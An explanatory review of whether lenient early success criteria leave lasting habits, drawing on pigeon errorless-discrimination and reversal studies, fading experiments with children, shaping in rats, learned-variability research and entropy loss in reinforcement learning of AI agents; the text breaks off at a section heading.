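# Do lenient early success criteria leave lasting habits in trained animals, people and AI agents?

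## What a lenient criterion is and how it could leave a habit

Animal trainers, teachers, sports coaches and engineers who train AI agents often start with a lenient success criterion and tighten it later. A success criterion is the rule that decides whether an attempt counts as correct. A lenient one accepts attempts that the final standard would reject, and tightening means moving to a stricter one during training. Leniency helps beginners because a learner who never succeeds has very little to learn from. But the learner may also pick up the loose version of the skill and keep it.

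A young child learning to spell may write "cake" as "kak". The literacy website Reading Rockets gives this as an example of invented spelling, a child's phonetic attempt at an unknown word, and says one advantage is that children can get their thoughts on paper without worrying over every word. Suppose a teacher accepts "kak" for a year and then insists on "cake". The early leniency may have no lasting effect, so that after some months of strict marking the child spells just as well as a classmate whom the teacher corrected from the first day. It may help, because the child wrote more and tried out more spellings. Or it may do harm, so that the child still sometimes writes "kak" years later.

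### Easy tasks, wide tolerances and partial credit

The teacher has several ways of going easy on the child, and people often cite research on one of them as evidence about another.

- An easy task: the teacher sets "cat" instead of "cake" and still accepts only the exact spelling.
- A wide tolerance: the teacher sets "cake" and marks "kak" as fully right.
- Partial credit: the teacher sets "cake" and gives "kak" two points out of four, for the "a" and the "k" in their proper places.

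Wide tolerance and partial credit are both lenient criteria, because the child earns something for an answer that would fail the final standard. An easy task is not lenient, because the child succeeds more often but must still spell each word correctly to do so. Errorless learning, in which trainers arrange the training so that the learner makes few or no mistakes, mostly relies on easy tasks.

Each arrangement could leave a habit in a different way. A child who starts with easy words might keep writing one letter per sound, which works for "cat" but fails for "cake" with its silent "e". Under a wide tolerance, "kak", "cak" and "cake" all get the same mark, so marking gives the child no reason to prefer the right one. Partial credit does give a reason, since "cake" gets twice as many marks as "kak", but the child might settle for steady half marks without ever getting a word fully right.

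### Reward, policy and exploration

Reward is whatever follows success and makes the successful behaviour more likely, such as grain for a pigeon, praise for a child or a number for a computer program. Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI that trains agents by trial and error using numerical rewards. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. As *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines it, a policy usually gives each possible action in a given situation a probability of being chosen. Exploration means trying actions other than the one the learner currently prefers.

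For movements the same ideas take a concrete form. van Mastrigt, van der Kooij and Smeets (2021), in *Pitfalls in quantifying exploration in reward-based motor learning*, put four published models of human and rat learning into common terms. In all of them an attempt is a sum:

endpoint = aim + exploration + motor noise

Exploration and motor noise are random draws from normal distributions centred on zero. In the simplest of the four models, the learner explores only after a failure. If the exploratory attempt succeeds, the learner shifts its aim by the amount it explored; otherwise its aim stays the same. Motor noise is unavoidable variation in movement, and the learner cannot use it because the model assumes that the brain does not register its size or direction. Success and failure are the only feedback, so a learner in this model that always succeeds never changes its aim.

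### Telling a habit from a passing effect

Scores during training are a bad guide to what will last. Schmidt and Bjork (1992), in *New Conceptualizations of Practice*, describe a 1978 experiment in which Landauer and Bjork showed people a list of names and tested them three times on each. People got about 95% right when the tests on a name came one after another, and about 43% when tests on four or five other names came in between. Half an hour later, the people who had the immediate tests got 33% right and the others got 41%. (The immediate tests made the task easier but left the criterion unchanged, so the experiment doesn't directly test leniency.) Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, therefore reserve "learning" for relatively permanent changes and use "performance" for what a trainer can observe during practice.

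Researchers use three kinds of later test to separate the two. A retention test repeats the trained task without the training aids after a break, usually of hours or days. Schmidt and Bjork insist that all groups take it under equal conditions. In a study of leniency, learners who began with a lenient criterion and learners who had a strict one throughout must therefore both be tested under the strict one. Otherwise a higher score may only reflect looser marking. A transfer test changes the task or the circumstances, as when the teacher asks for "lake" and "bake" after weeks of "cake".

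A reversal test swaps the right and wrong choices. In *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, 22 birds learned to peck either a blue or a yellow circle for food. Once a bird chose correctly 90% of the time in two consecutive sessions, the experimenters switched the rewarded colour and measured how well the bird adjusted over the next session of 50 trials. Slow reversal is a sign that a choice is hard to change, but not that it was sloppy to begin with, because a precise habit can be just as persistent.

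Almost any learner will fail more often on the day the standard rises, so a drop in success right after that is weak evidence of a lasting effect. To establish a lasting effect, a study needs to show that learners who had the lenient phase still perform differently on a later strict test from learners who had a comparable amount of practice without it.

### A worked example

Take a learner that has to hit a point on a line, and let the error be the distance by which an attempt misses, positive on one side and negative on the other. With a tolerance of ε, the criterion is:

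reward = 1 if |error| ≤ ε, and 0 otherwise

The robot-learning paper *Learning by Playing* (2018) defines its tasks by the same rule, with a reward of 1 inside a small region around the goal and 0 everywhere else. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, which is the learner's spread. The chance of reward is then

P(reward) = Φ((ε − μ)/σ) − Φ((−ε − μ)/σ)

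where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. *The gradient of the reinforcement landscape influences sensorimotor learning* calculates people's chances of reward in a reaching task in much the same way, from a normal distribution of reaches around an intended aim.

A beginner has a mean error of 4 with a spread of 1. With ε = 2, about 2.3% of its attempts earn a reward, or one in 44. With ε = 0.5, about 0.02% do, or roughly one in 4,400. At 200 attempts a day, that is four or five rewards a day compared with one every three weeks. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes the same problem with all-or-nothing goal rewards, which give the agent no guidance until it reaches the goal. The only argument for the lenient criterion is that it gives this beginner some rewards to learn from.

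If the learner improves under ε = 2 until its mean error is 1, and its spread is still 1, it succeeds on 84% of attempts. Moving its aim to the centre would raise that to 95%. Keeping the same aim but cutting the spread to 0.3 would raise it to 99.96%. So becoming consistent raises the success rate at least as much as becoming accurate does. A learner that becomes consistent first has almost nothing left to gain from accuracy, so it can keep aiming off-centre.

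Then the trainer tightens the criterion to ε = 0.5.

| Spread of attempts (mean error 1) | Success with ε = 2 | Success with ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | about 24% |
| 0.3 | 99.96% | about 5% |
| 0.1 | practically 100% | about 3 in 10 million |

All three learners have the same aim. The one with a spread of 1 looked worst under the lenient criterion, but under the strict criterion it has plenty of successes to learn from. The learner with a spread of 0.1 had no failures under the lenient criterion, but at 200 attempts a day it would now wait about 48 years for its next reward. It is four times closer to the target than the beginner was, yet it succeeds about 800 times less often under the strict criterion.

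A small spread leaves a learner stuck only if its aim is also off target and the standard tightens in one large jump. If the learner with a spread of 0.1 had centred its attempts on the target, it would have hit every time under either criterion. If the trainer had first gone from 2 to 1, half the attempts of even the narrowest learner would still have earned a reward, and those would have been the half nearer the target. Tolerance curricula for robots, which shrink ε in stages, can take advantage of this.

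### Whether the variation comes back

The table assumes that the spread stays the same after tightening, which is too pessimistic for many learners. Variability normally falls as training succeeds. Dhawale, Smith and Ölveczky (2017), in *The Role of Variability in Motor Learning*, describe it as high at first and shrinking as the learner homes in on well-rewarded movements. But failure can raise it again. In the simplest model above, failure switches exploration on, so the failures caused by tightening would restart the exploration needed to meet the new criterion. Van Mastrigt, Smeets and van der Kooij (2020), in *Quantifying exploration in reward-based motor learning*, found that people shifting their weight towards a target varied their movements more after unrewarded attempts than after rewarded ones.

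In *Adaptive Regulation of Motor Variability*, Dhawale, Miyamoto and colleagues (2019) trained rats to push a joystick at a target angle for water and analysed millions of attempts. According to *If it ain't broke, don't fix it*, an account from Harvard's engineering school, the rats too varied their movements more or less depending on how the last 10 to 15 attempts had gone, as long as the experimenters kept moving the target. When the target stayed in one place for many sessions, the rats stopped reacting to recent results, and their variability changed only over several thousand attempts. A long, stable lenient phase might therefore leave an animal slow to start searching again, but this is a guess, because keeping a target in place is different from narrowing it.

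*Clustering analysis of movement kinematics in reinforcement learning* (Sidarta, Komar and Ostry, 2021) is closer to the question, because it includes data from people whose tolerance shrank during training. People reached with a robot arm towards a hidden zone, and their only feedback was whether they had hit it. For 22 of them, the zone was at first wide enough to include about half of their untrained movements, then narrowed after 50 attempts and again, to 0.8 cm, after 100. For 30 others it was 1 cm throughout. The analysis sorted all movements into 16 types and counted a switch of type from one attempt to the next as exploration. Exploration fell over the four blocks of training in the constant group but stayed high to the end in the narrowing group, so the lenient start had not made these people settle into fixed movements.

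The narrowing group scored worse after the tightening, with 10.7 successes in the third block of 50 attempts against 17.7 for the constant group, then 14.0 against 17.4 in the last. The final gap probably means little, because a zone 20% narrower would by itself cut 17.4 successes to about 14 if attempts fell evenly around it. Only the third block's shortfall then needs another explanation, and it looks temporary. The two groups also came from separate earlier experiments. Sidarta and colleagues argue that too much exploration harms later learning, since people who explored more early on had fewer successes late (a correlation of −0.43). However, that figure pools both groups, and the narrowing group both explored more and had the smaller final target.

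There is some evidence, on a small scale, that a lenient criterion can help later learning by leaving movements more variable. In *Can moving in a redundant workspace accelerate motor adaptation?*, people practised reaching to targets that left one direction of movement loosely constrained. Their movements varied more in that direction during practice and, to a lesser degree, in the later test. In that test they also adapted faster along the same direction, at least in part of the workspace.

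AI agents have no built-in tendency to vary their behavior more after failure unless the training algorithm supplies one. Engineers track variation in language models as entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probabilities over possible next words. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a training run on a search agent in which entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps and the agent stopped exploring. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) explains why such a fall can stall training. Some common algorithms, including GRPO, score each sampled answer relative to the model's other answers to the same question, and when the answers are nearly identical, the scores barely differ. The model's answers would then all pass a lenient grader or all fail a strict one, leaving it little to learn from either way. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds, however,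 that while GRPO loses entropy, two related algorithms, DAPO and GSPO, tend to preserve it, and that the numerical precision of the computation also makes a difference.

None of these language-model results comes from changing a success criterion, so they show only that models can lose variation during training and that how much they lose depends on the method. Together with the arithmetic, they suggest a prediction that can be tested against the cases: an early lenient criterion should have a lasting effect to the extent that the learner has lost variation by the time the criterion is tightened and does not regain it after starting to fail.

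## Pigeons and children taught to discriminate without errors

If learners get stuck because they lose variation, the clearest cases should be learners that have hardly ever made a mistake. Herbert Terrace produced such learners in the early 1960s, when he taught pigeons to peck a red light and ignore a green one with almost no pecks at the green. His errorless method made the task easy but kept the criterion constant, so only pecks at the red light could ever earn food. These experiments can therefore show how a learner copes with later failure after very little early failure, but not whether leniency leaves a sloppy habit, because the birds were never rewarded for sloppy responses.

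### Terrace's fading procedure

A pigeon in these experiments faces a key, a small disc on the wall that the experimenter lights alternately red and green. Red is the positive stimulus, so pecking it brings grain. Green is the negative stimulus, and each peck at it counts as an error. In conventional training, the bird first sees only red until it pecks steadily, and then a bright green starts to appear in between. The bird pecks green too, and stops only after a great many unrewarded pecks.

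Terrace (1963), in *Discrimination Learning With and Without "Errors"*, changed the training by introducing the negative stimulus early, before the bird had much of a pecking habit, and by making it brief and dim at first. The positive stimulus was a red key at full brightness for 5 seconds. The negative stimulus began as a dark key lasting half a second, so the bird had little to peck at and hardly any time to peck. Over many presentations, Terrace lengthened and brightened it until it was a fully green key lasting 5 seconds and differed from the positive stimulus only in colour. By then, the bird had not acquired the habit of pecking it.

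To see which change mattered, Terrace compared early with late introduction, and gradual ("progressive") introduction with introduction at full strength from the start ("constant"). Over 28 sessions, birds trained the conventional way, with late and constant introduction, averaged more than 3,000 errors, while birds given early and progressive introduction averaged about 25. Birds that had only one of the two changes still made errors, so he needed both.

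He then taught the trained birds to tell lines apart instead of colours. He superimposed a vertical line on the red key and a horizontal line on the green one, so that the birds could still use the colours, and gradually faded the colours out. Birds trained this way learned to tell the lines apart with few or no errors.

### Did errors leave a mark on the birds?

Terrace thought that the errorless birds had learned in a different way, because they lacked several side effects of ordinary training. One is behavioural contrast, in which a bird that learns that pecking green brings no reward starts pecking red faster than before, although red is rewarded no more than it was. Another is peak shift, in which a bird given a range of colours pecks most at one slightly further from green than the red it was trained on.

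The third side effect is that the negative stimulus becomes unpleasant. *An Experimental Study of By-products of Successive Discrimination Learning in the Pigeon* (Damron, 1974), a master's thesis that reviews the dispute, describes birds flapping their wings and turning away from the key when the negative stimulus came on. When given a second key that briefly switched the stimulus off, the birds learned to use it, and they kept using it when each escape took five pecks. Terrace argued that unrewarded pecking makes the negative stimulus aversive and inhibitory, meaning that it suppresses pecking. On his account, the stimulus stays neutral for a bird that never pecks it.

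Terrace supported his account by giving trained pigeons a tranquilliser. The birds that had learned with errors started pecking the negative stimulus again, while the errorless birds kept ignoring it. In a 1968 experiment that Damron also reviews, Grusec found a large peak shift after ordinary training and a negligible one after errorless training. She then gave half the birds in each group electric shocks while the negative stimulus was on. The shocked errorless birds showed a substantial peak shift, as Terrace's account would predict if unpleasantness produces the shift.

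But even on Terrace's account, most of this wears off. He reported that contrast and peak shift disappear with extended training, and that the unpleasantness fades soon after the bird learns the discrimination. A bird that learned with thousands of errors should therefore come to resemble an errorless one on these measures if training continues long enough.

Later experiments also cast doubt on the difference itself. In *Inhibitory Control and Errorless Discrimination Learning*, Karpicke and Hearst (1975) challenged the claim that the negative stimulus stays neutral. In the standard test, experimenters show a bird many colours and count its pecks at each. If the negative colour inhibits pecking, the counts should dip there and rise on either side, whereas a neutral colour should give a flat line. Terrace had found flat lines in errorless birds, but he had tested them without food, and they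 pecked so little at any colour that the counts had no room to dip, a problem known as a floor effect.

Karpicke and Hearst trained birds by Terrace's fading method, using unpublished details he supplied. During the test they rewarded some pecks so that the birds kept pecking, and most of the errorless birds pecked least at the negative colour. Karpicke and Hearst concluded that a stimulus becomes inhibitory because it is paired with the absence of food, and that a bird can learn this without pecking it. Their result is hard to dismiss because they followed both Terrace's method and his standard for calling a bird errorless.

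Behavioral contrast was not a reliable sign of errors either. Kodera and Rilling (1976), in *Procedural Antecedents of Behavioral Contrast*, found it in their pigeons regardless of how many errors the birds had made. Rilling, Kramer and Richards had already trained four groups of pigeons, introducing the negative stimulus early or late and in constant or progressive form, and counted how often each bird used an escape key. According to Damron, the correlation between a bird's errors and its escapes was +0.06, practically zero. Terrace himself failed to find a relationship in 1973 and suggested that birds might differ in how well they tolerate frustration.

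A simpler explanation is that the side effects come from losing reward. Two experiments from 1972 separated the loss of reward from the drop in pecking by giving birds free food during one stimulus. The birds pecked less but ate as much as before, and neither experiment found contrast. Damron's own experiment also supports this explanation. Four groups of five pigeons had to tell a vertical line from one tilted by 30 or 60 degrees, and each reward gave them either 2.5 or 5 seconds at the food hopper. He found no true peak shift, but the side effects varied with how much reward the birds lost and with the angle between the lines.

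So the number of early errors seems to affect the bird's later reactions much less than Terrace believed. But none of these tests required the bird to learn a new rule.

### When the food stops

Terrace found one weakness in his errorless birds. For *Extinction of a discriminative operant following discrimination learning with and without errors* (1969), he trained pigeons to peck red and leave green alone, then stopped rewarding pecks at either colour while the two continued to alternate. Errorless birds that had earned food for every peck at red now pecked green persistently for the first time. Those that had earned food for only some of their pecks at red went on ignoring green.

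These two sets of birds also differed in whether they could peck freely or had separate trials, so Terrace ran a second experiment with separate trials and food for only some responses to red. Again, the birds ignored green when the food stopped. So errorless learning alone did not make the discrimination fragile. It broke down in birds that had learned without errors and had also received food for every response to red during training.

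This is the pigeon result most like the effect of a lenient criterion, because leniency also makes unrewarded attempts rare. It suggests that a trainer could protect an easily learned skill by occasionally withholding the reward for a correct response, which is different from accepting worse responses. But pecking green is a mistake only while it goes unrewarded, and if the rule has changed to reward it, the bird needs to do it.

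### When the rule reverses

In *Discrimination reversal following learning without "errors"*, Marsh and Johnson (1968) trained pigeons by Terrace's method and then swapped the stimuli, so that pecking the formerly negative one now brought food. Most of the errorless birds failed to learn the new rule. They did not peck the formerly negative key in five days of reversal training, so they could not discover that it now brought food.

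These pigeons had no special attachment to the old rule. Their pecking at the formerly positive key died away much as it did in a control group that had received continuous reward in the original training. When the old choice stopped working, they stopped responding and didn't try the other key, whereas the learner in the simple model of reaching would have started to explore. A single rewarded peck at the new key might have been enough to get them started, so five days without one is poor evidence that they couldn't have relearned.

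Birds trained with errors should handle a reversal better than birds trained without them, because they once pecked the negative stimulus often. Terrace also noticed that these birds still occasionally pecked at it in bursts after learning the discrimination. Those pecks go unrewarded under the original rule, but after a reversal the bird could discover from a single burst that the rule has changed.

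*Reversal following Errorless Discrimination Learning* (1976), a small replication, gives much weaker support. Three pigeons learned to tell red from green by the late-constant method and three by the early-progressive method. All three late-constant birds made errors while learning, and two of the three early-progressive birds made none. After the reversal, both groups began responding to the formerly negative colour at essentially the same rate, except for one early-progressive bird that needed substantially more exposure. The abstract's conclusion that errorless learning slows reversal therefore rests on one bird out of three. Even that bird seems to have had less trouble with the reversal than most of Marsh and Johnson's.

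Pigeons on a different kind of task showed no such problem. In *Errorless learning of a conditional temporal discrimination*, Arantes and Machado (2011) taught pigeons to peck a red key on the left after a 2-second signal and a green key on the right after a 10-second signal. One group learned by trial and error, and the other learned by an errorless procedure and made significantly fewer mistakes. When the experimenters switched the correct keys, the two groups did about equally well. The groups also responded similarly to signals of intermediate length. The only lasting difference they report favours the errorless birds. After long signals, a delay of up to 16 seconds before the choice seemed to disrupt these birds less than the others.

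The design of the task could explain why these birds reversed normally. Both keys appeared together, and each was correct about half the time, so every bird had been fed for pecking both keys. No bird had learned to avoid either key before the reversal. In Terrace's procedure, only one stimulus appears at a time and the bird does not have to peck, so it can go five days without finding out that the rule has changed.

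More recent work on pigeons fits this explanation. *When is a Choice not a Choice?* tested birds on a mid-session reversal, showing one stimulus at a time as Terrace did. The results suggested that the birds had learned a separate rule for each stimulus. A bird that learned this way would have no reason to infer that green is now rewarded because red no longer is.

### Why the children did better

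Robinson and Storm ran the corresponding experiment with 18 first-graders and got the opposite result to Marsh and Johnson. They reported it in *Effects of error and errorless discrimination acquisition on reversal learning* (1978). Some of the children learned a discrimination by trial and error, some through graded steps that kept errors low, and some with instructions. Robinson and Storm then reversed the rule twice. The children who had learned through graded steps or instructions made fewer errors through both reversals than those who had learned by trial and error.

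The experiment was small, but if errorless learning generally made learners rigid, the children should have shown some sign of it. The difference may be that children can reason about the rule. A child who picks red and gets nothing can work out that the answer must now be green, even without having tried green before. Adults do this readily. In experiments where the correct choice switched at an unpredictable point in each session, people typically made one error and changed over, while pigeons kept making mistakes around the switch. Instructions may also have helped, since a child who has heard a rule in words can replace it with the opposite rule in one step.

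But the pigeon and child studies also used different tasks, and Arantes and Machado's pigeons learned the reversed discrimination normally after errorless training. The task may therefore matter more than the species. Giving both kinds of task to both pigeons and children could settle which matters more.

A trainer can also make the reversal itself easy. Schusterman (1966), in *Serial discrimination-reversal learning with and without errors by the California sea lion*, worked with one animal that chose between shapes under water and already had a strong preference based on size. At each reversal he paired the preferred size with the shape that had just become correct, then shrank the size difference until only the shapes differed. The sea lion made almost no errors over three reversals. It turned its head towards the stimuli most often partway through the shrinking, which Schusterman took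 as a sign that its attention was moving from size to shape. Intensive training at that stage made it unnecessary to shrink the difference very gradually.

Without special training, sea lions keep choosing the old stimulus after a reversal. Fading solved that problem by getting the animal to make the newly correct choice at once, for reasons it already had. Marsh and Johnson's pigeons went from an easy first stage to a reversal without any preparation, so the abrupt change may have contributed as much to their failure as errorless learning did.

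### Learning the prompt instead of the task

Fading has another risk, unrelated to reversals. The learner may rely on the temporary cue and never learn the one that is supposed to replace it. Schwartz, Firestone and Terry (1971), in *Fading techniques and concept learning in children*, describe a preschool child who was learning to tell a backward C from a normal one. The teacher first made the letters different sizes, and the child answered without errors but went back to guessing once the letters were the same size. The child eventually learned when the teacher instead paired the normal C with an O and gradually opened the O until it became a backward C. This second kind of fading changed the shape itself, so the child had to look at the shape from the beginning.

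Schwartz and colleagues tested this idea with 60 first-graders. A child saw two drawings at a time, one symmetrical and one not, and won a marble for picking the symmetrical one. Some of the 48 pairs were rotated so that remembering particular shapes would not be enough. Twenty children saw all the drawings in the same full colour. For another 20, the whole symmetrical figure started out paler than the other, which made it easy to pick but had nothing to do with symmetry. For the last 20, only half of the symmetrical figure started out paler, so the boundary between light and dark ran along its axis. In both fading groups, the colour difference shrank by one step after each correct answer and grew by one step after each wrong answer. A child counted as having learned the concept after getting ten in a row right with no colour cue.

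| | Whole figure paler | Half the figure paler | No colour cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children who learned the concept | 20% | 60% | 70% |
| Average number of errors | 12.3 | 8.25 | 8.8 |
| Error rate while the cue was there | 6% | 5% | no such trials |
| Error rate once the cue was gone | 36% | 20% | 18% |

The children who saw paler whole figures did nearly perfectly until the cue disappeared, and then made errors at twice the rate of children who had never had a cue. Schwartz and colleagues explain this as blocking, in which mastering one cue keeps a learner from learning a second that gives the same answer. These children had to give up a rule that had always worked and search for another with no hint of where to look.

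The 20% figure probably overstates the harm. Each error brought the colour cue back, so the struggling children had fewer trials without it in which to get ten in a row. The experiment also ended after 48 pairs, and they might have caught up with more practice. But even the more sensible kind of fading didn't help. The children who learned symmetry from the half-pale figures took 29.5 trials on average, compared with 15.3 for those who learned it without any cue.

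Terrace's pigeons managed a similar change from colours to lines, so an unrelated cue doesn't always block learning. Schwartz and colleagues point to earlier experiments where switching between kinds of cue failed because the fading was not gradual enough, and their own series had only six levels. Symmetry is also harder to detect than the angle of a line. Fading can also succeed where ordinary training fails. Schwartz and colleagues cite preschoolers who learned to match rotated triangles only when a brightness cue faded out, and a brain-damaged quail that learned to tell vertical from horizontal by fading after more than 2,000 trials of standard training had failed.

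### Errorless teaching in practice

Teachers and therapists still use these methods. *Prompting Brief Packet* (Sam, 2024), a guide for people who teach autistic learners, describes prompting as any help that assists a learner in using a skill. It notes that some people call this errorless learning, and it treats prompting as a foundation for several other teaching methods. In such teaching, the risk from Schwartz's experiment is that the learner may answer correctly only while someone is prompting.

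People with severe memory loss have a stronger reason to avoid errors. Someone who can't remember a mistake can't learn from it, but may still become more likely to repeat it, because habits can form without conscious memory. The benefit may also depend on the learner in movement training. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effects of errorless motor learning* (2026) includes one comparison of children's movement patterns in which practice with few errors had a significant advantage only for children with intellectual disability.

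*Procedural Learning and Memory Rehabilitation in Korsakoff's Syndrome* (2015), a review of research on a severe memory disorder, comes closest to addressing later flexibility. It covers four studies of errorless learning and finds mixed results, with benefits over trial and error for some things, such as names and practical procedures. It also warns that errorless techniques are likely to produce fixed patterns of behaviour that are hard to change afterwards. This resembles what Marsh and Johnson found in pigeons, but the disorder itself could be the cause, since these patients have trouble learning anything new, including a changed version of an old routine. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to teach a routine to one group of patients without errors and to another by trial and error, then change one step and compare how quickly the groups adapt.

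## Rats shaped to press a bar and students rewarded for varied routes

Shaping rewards responses that will later count as failures, whereas the pigeons and children in the errorless experiments earned food or marbles only for correct choices. A rat that has never seen a lever won't press it, so the trainer may first give food when the rat turns towards the lever, then only when it comes close, then only when it touches the lever, and finally only when it pushes the lever down. Every criterion but the last is lenient. If leniency leaves habits, the trained rat's presses should still show traces of the earlier stages, or be less precise than those of a rat held to the final criterion much sooner.

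### Ranking an attempt against the learner's own record

A trainer who judges by eye can tighten too fast and leave the animal with no rewards at all. A percentile schedule avoids this. The trainer compares each attempt with the learner's last m attempts and rewards it if it beats at least k of them. If the learner is getting neither better nor worse, the new attempt is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places in the ranking, so

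P(reward) = (m + 1 − k)/(m + 1)

If a learner must beat at least seven of nine earlier attempts to earn a reward, the chance of reward is 3 in 10, whether the learner is clumsy or expert. The criterion is lenient for a beginner and tightens automatically as the attempts improve.

Such a schedule would help the consistent but off-centre learner in the worked example, which faced a 48-year wait for a reward. About 30% of its attempts would now be rewarded, and the rewarded attempts would have an average error of 0.88 instead of 1. If it moved its aim to that average and repeated the process, five moves would bring it inside the strict tolerance of 0.5. But the criterion also loosens when the learner gets worse, so the trainer still needs a fixed standard at the end.

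Scott (1982), in *A Model of Response-Reinforcer Contingency*, used percentile schedules to teach rats which way to push a joystick, a weighted steel rod that hung from the chamber ceiling and could move in any direction until it touched a metal ring. Scott varied how closely food depended on the direction of the push and measured this with the phi coefficient. Phi is 1 when food follows every push that meets the criterion and no others, and 0 when food is equally likely whether or not a push meets it. If half of a rat's pushes meet the criterion and all of those earn food, but half of the other pushes earn food too, phi is about 0.58.

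Across three experiments, the higher phi was, the more closely the rats' pushes settled around the target direction, so rats given loosely targeted rewards were less accurate. But the experiments measured this accuracy while rewards were still loosely targeted, and the rats might have caught up once bad pushes no longer earned rewards.

### Does accepting anything fix a habit?

Davis and Platt had used the same joystick in 1978 to try the most lenient criterion possible. As Scott describes it, they gave rats food for pushing in any direction. Each rat began with its own preferred direction, and these preferences didn't grow, whether food followed every push or only some. They should have grown if reward strengthened whatever came just before it. When Davis and Platt rewarded only the pushes nearest a target, the rats' pushes quickly clustered around it.

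Catania (2021) ran a similar test on finer details of the response, in three small pilot studies of one trial each. Giving food after a lever press with the paw in one exact position did not make that position more likely on the next press. One trial is very little training, but together with the joystick result, this suggests that rewarding a sloppy response once or even often doesn't necessarily make that particular response habitual.

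People also keep varying the parts of their behaviour that a rule doesn't restrict. In one experiment in *Noncriterial behavioral variability and related topographic bias in humans* (Jones and Mechner, 2020), eight people spent ten sessions typing strings of at least 12 letters for money. They could not repeat either of the last two letters within a string, but they could type the same string every time. Their strings remained highly varied, though they favoured some keys and avoided others.

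Animals can settle into a narrower range of behaviour because it is convenient, even when the reward doesn't require it. In a 1951 experiment by Antonitis, rats got food for poking their noses anywhere along a 20-inch slot, and over time they all drifted towards the middle. Scott points out that the food cup was on the opposite wall, closest to the middle of the slot, so the rats may simply have poked there because it meant less running.

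### Narrowing the zone for a lever press

Herrick (1964), in *The Successive Differentiation of a Lever Displacement Response*, tightened a tolerance much as the worked example does. A rat earned food if the furthest point of its lever press fell inside a certain zone. Herrick used eight zones, each narrower than the last, starting with 3 to 44 degrees and ending with 24 to 29 degrees.

The rats adjusted to each new zone. Their presses became less variable, and the most common press was always at the zone's lower edge, as if they pushed no harder than they had to. A press of 3 degrees had been enough for a reward at the start, but the rats did not stick with it once it was no longer rewarded.

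However, a rat that aims at the edge misses a lot of food. If its presses scatter evenly around the edge, about half fall short, and most of the unrewarded presses in Herrick's data did fall just below the limit. In the narrowest zone, pushing 2.5 degrees further would have centred the rats' aim, but they never made that correction. They needed more presses for each reward as the zones shrank, and prolonged training at 24 to 29 degrees brought no improvement.

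The plateau might be a habit from the lenient stages, when the lightest acceptable press had worked well. But rats that started with the narrow zone might also aim low to save effort, and rats may be unable to feel a difference of a few degrees. Herrick's experiment can't separate these explanations because all the training went from wide to narrow. Separating them would require a second group of rats that reached the narrowest zone quickly and then had the same amount of practice.

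### Pigeons that seemed stuck in a routine

Pigeon experiments show how much such a comparison can matter. In 1982, the psychologist Barry Schwartz gave pigeons food for pecking two keys four times each, in any order. A fifth peck on either key ended the trial without food. There are 70 acceptable orders, but each bird came to rely on one, usually four pecks on one key followed by four on the other. After 40 sessions, the birds earned food on 66% of trials.

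Schwartz then tightened the rule so that the order also had to differ from the one on the previous trial. Birds under this rule earned food on only 36% of trials, because they kept repeating a favourite order or pecked one key too often. Schwartz suspected that the lenient rule had left them with a bad habit and tried the stricter rule on new birds that had never had the lenient one, but they failed as well.

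The problem was the requirement to peck each key four times. Only 70 of the 256 possible eight-peck sequences meet it, so a bird that pecked at random would earn food on about 27% of trials. When Page and Neuringer (1985) dropped this requirement and asked only for a sequence different from the last one, pigeons succeeded on more than 90% of trials. Without the new birds for comparison, the lenient phase would have seemed to cause a failure that was due to the four-per-key rule, which gave the birds little reason to vary their pecks.

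This may also explain why Schwartz's pigeons settled into routines and the joystick rats did not. A rat lost nothing by pushing in a new direction, but a pigeon that changed its usual order risked making a fifth peck and losing the reward. A lenient criterion seems more likely to narrow behaviour when most alternatives to a safe routine fail.

### Variation as something people learn

Patricia Stokes, a psychologist at Barnard College in New York, proposed that people who learn a skill also learn how much to vary it from one attempt to the next, and that they keep the level of variation that brought them early success. Stokes, Lai and colleagues set out this learned-variability model in a 2008 paper, *Effects of Practice on Variability, Effects of Variability on Transfer*, and tested it in five experiments. They treat it as part of a wider pattern in which past rewards also shape the form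 of a response, citing Stokes and Balsam (1991), and its speed, citing Weiner (1969).

A learner's level of variation can stay the same while the methods change. A child may start the school year switching between guessing at sums, recalling answers and counting everything on their fingers. By the end of the year, the child may have replaced guessing with counting up from the larger number but still switch between three methods. A learner who succeeds early by doing one thing should acquire a low level of variation, as should one who tries many things early and fails.

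The model predicts that if a stricter rule later demands more variation, the learner will vary more for a while and then drift back. Stokes and colleagues suggest that people feel anxious when they have to vary more than they are used to and bored when they have to vary less. This is speculation, since none of their experiments measured either feeling.

To study this, they used a computer game in which the player steers a diamond from the top of a triangle to the bottom. Each press of the left or right arrow key moves it down one row. A route takes seven presses, so there are 2⁷ = 128 routes, leading to eight exits labelled A to H. Only one route leads to each corner exit, but 35 lead to each of the two middle exits. A route earns a point if it ends at an exit that currently counts.

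Some players also had to satisfy a lag rule, under which a route earns a reward only if it differs from the last n routes. With a lag of 2, for example, a player who has just used routes X and Y must take a third route. Players can satisfy this rule indefinitely without choosing at random, by rotating through n + 1 routes. In an earlier version of the game, some players systematically changed one press at a time, going from five rights to four rights and a left, then to three rights and two lefts.

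Without the lag rule, the game rewards a player who reaches the right exit by the same route every time. It is therefore a lenient version of the game with the rule, which would reject those repeated routes.

### When the demand for variety comes

Stokes and colleagues summarise a 2001 study in which Stokes and Balsam tested whether the timing of a requirement to vary matters. Students playing a computer game faced a very high requirement for variation at different points in their training, and the experimenters later relaxed it. When the requirement came at the very start, students tried many things but mostly failed, and their variation did not last. When it came late, they varied more only while they had to, then returned to their earlier, lower level. Only students who faced the requirement shortly after learning the basics kept varying after it was relaxed.

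These results support a short lenient phase, because the students needed some success before the demanding rule could teach them anything. A long lenient phase had a drawback, though. It seems to have fixed the level of variation that the late group returned to when nobody required more. They could still increase their variation when the rule demanded it, which is the ability trainers usually worry about.

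Stokes and colleagues draw a parallel with a movement experiment by Lai, Shea, Wulf and Wright (2000). People who practised one version of a task for 54 trials and then switched to varied practice later made fewer errors than people who practised in the opposite order. Their explanation is that the first group had mastered the basic task before practising variations. Lai's team changed the type of practice, not the success criterion, so the experiment supports the idea of learning the basics first but provides little evidence about leniency.

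### Five experiments with the maze

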